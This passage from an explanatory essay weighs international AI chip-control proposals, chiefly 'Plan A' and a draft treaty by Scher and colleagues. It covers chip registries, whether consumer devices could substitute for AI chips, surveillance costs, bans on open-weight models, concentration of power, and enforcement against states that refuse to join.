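| Reversible | Successful tampering with monitors; AI companies' political influence; countries' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Most of the reversible problems are political, while the nearly irreversible ones are technical. If a government waited for public opinion or relations with China to improve, the technical means of restraint might be gone by then. For example, countries that now refuse inspections could accept them in a crisis, but if someone had already published a dangerous model that runs on a few chips, inspecting large data centers would no longer contain it.

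The analysis doesn't establish how long a government has to act. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or which model will be the first that must not spread, and concludes that governments should act early. That conclusion better supports inexpensive steps that would be useful under many policies. It doesn't justify every possible restriction, because the same uncertainty will exist every year.

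Barnett proposes several such steps. Governments could require new chips to prove their location before they will run, report AI capabilities to one another, and sell chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections. They could also discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead. That would keep chips at fewer sites but leave universities and start-ups more dependent on a few cloud companies.

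### Could phones and laptops replace AI chips?

A registry of AI chips would be much less useful if someone could train a leading model on consumer devices. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, in which Alexander defends Plan A. He adds that nobody could enlist so many devices secretly. The number needed is

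devices = training operations ÷ (speed per device × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

Suppose 6 billion phones and computers, each able to do a trillion operations per second, had six months to repeat Grok 4's training run.

| Share of peak speed achieved | Devices needed | Share of the world's devices |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 105 million | 2% |
| 10% | 320 million | 5% |
| 5% | 630 million | 11% |
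| 1% | 3.2 billion | 53% |

On these assumptions, Plan A's estimate is about right if linked devices achieve 5 to 10 percent of their peak speed, which may be optimistic with today's methods. The weights of a large model take up about a terabyte, and a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take 22 hours to send them once. A phone could also hold only a small part of the model. Alexander says the largest training run so far on widely separated computers reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and those computers had AI chips.

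The weaker assumption is that all devices are alike. If a good gaming graphics card has a tenth of an H100's peak speed and achieves 5 percent of that speed, about 6.4 million cards could do the same work, equal to about a tenth of a percent of the number of devices in the world. Collecting that many cards in secret would also be hard, but the most powerful consumer hardware clearly matters much more than the average phone.

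Better algorithms would also reduce the number of devices needed to match today's models. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 630 million devices in the table would fall to 23 million after three years. Consumer hardware is a poor substitute for AI chips now, but it could become a practical way to reach today's level of capability well before it can match the leading models of the time.

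Plan A includes a response if consumer hardware production is on course to double, which at present growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments could cap production and let companies trade permits, or require chips that can't train AI. People could keep the devices they already own.

### Surveillance and ordinary uses

Critics called Plan A a "global panopticon", a system of total surveillance. Alexander compares its rules to those for controlled medicines such as the sedative Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale, yet a month's supply costs about $14. He concedes that these rules cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. He expects Plan A to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent and to make chipmaking one of the most heavily regulated American industries.

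The comparison with medicine works well for factories and sales but less well for data center inspections, because a data center's records can reveal more than a pharmacist's, including trade secrets and private conversations. Under the draft agreement, a developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to show inspectors all its code and data. Inspectors couldn't take data away, but the technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. Interviewing researchers and tracking their jobs would go further still, and the medicine rules have no close equivalent.

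One objection to treating AI chips like weapons is that they also have many legitimate uses. One critical essay is titled *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. To allow for legitimate uses, the proposals would restrict training but let people run approved models, and the draft agreement allows exemptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down chip production and destroying existing chips, which might give the world a decade's warning if a country broke the agreement. They decided this wasn't clearly worth losing all the chips' benefits.

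That protects present uses better than future ones. A hospital could keep using today's AI but might never get the better general-purpose model that would have found a new treatment. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how dangerous the better model would be. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify it.

### Open models and concentrated power

Plan A would end the training of new open-weight (downloadable) models after 2030, but governments wouldn't search people's computers for old ones. Alexander considers the ban a real drawback but doubts that companies would give away models that might cost $10 billion to train by then. Publishing the research is supposed to spread the technology instead. The plan forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

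Having ten companies is better than having one, but they can't replace a model that thousands of researchers and small businesses can modify themselves. Alexander also worries that a government might adopt the ban but drop the requirement to publish research. The draft agreement would let people keep using existing open models but limit how much anyone could improve them.

Scher and colleagues accept that their scheme creates tools an authoritarian government could misuse. They argue that an uncontrolled race is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Their argument is strongest if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, the new inspection powers would exist long before they provided any protection. The United States and China would also hold most of those powers, since other countries would have no vote on the council unless those two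 admitted them.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related criticism of Plan A, that it doesn't specify how countries would make decisions together. One of the plan's authors replied by inviting proposals for a better structure and said that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. That may be true at first, but countries sharing a ceiling on AI would soon have to decide when to raise it, and a scheme with no way to settle disputes could collapse over the first serious one.

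Control could also become concentrated inside the United States. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a president who believed superintelligence was near would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands. Friedman, by contrast, sees a risk that even a determined president might be unable to carry out the plan, because Congress, the courts and the states all have power over data centers, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

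### What if a rival refuses?

In a reply defending the plan, the AI Futures Project says it thinks China might agree to a deal because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. It concedes that this argument weakens if China catches up or doesn't think a lead of a few months could be fatal. But if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since it would have less of a lead to give up. The difficulty is finding a time when both governments are worried enough to sign.

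Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might provide a couple of years. Their draft agreement offers other countries access to chips if they join, and denies chips and chipmaking equipment to those that stay out. Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because China doesn't recognize it as a state. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it could accept chip inspections the same way.

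Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces despite deep distrust. But Russia and the United States stopped carrying out the last of these treaties in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. If a chip agreement ended that way, each country would still have its chips and could resume training within weeks, which is why the draft would limit how many chips factories make.

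The draft agreement provides for sanctions against countries that refuse to stop dangerous AI work and, if sanctions fail, for action to disrupt the work. Barnett says this might mean military force in extreme cases. That threat might deter a small country with one large data center. But the same threat against the United States or China would risk nuclear war, so the scheme would have to depend on their continued consent.
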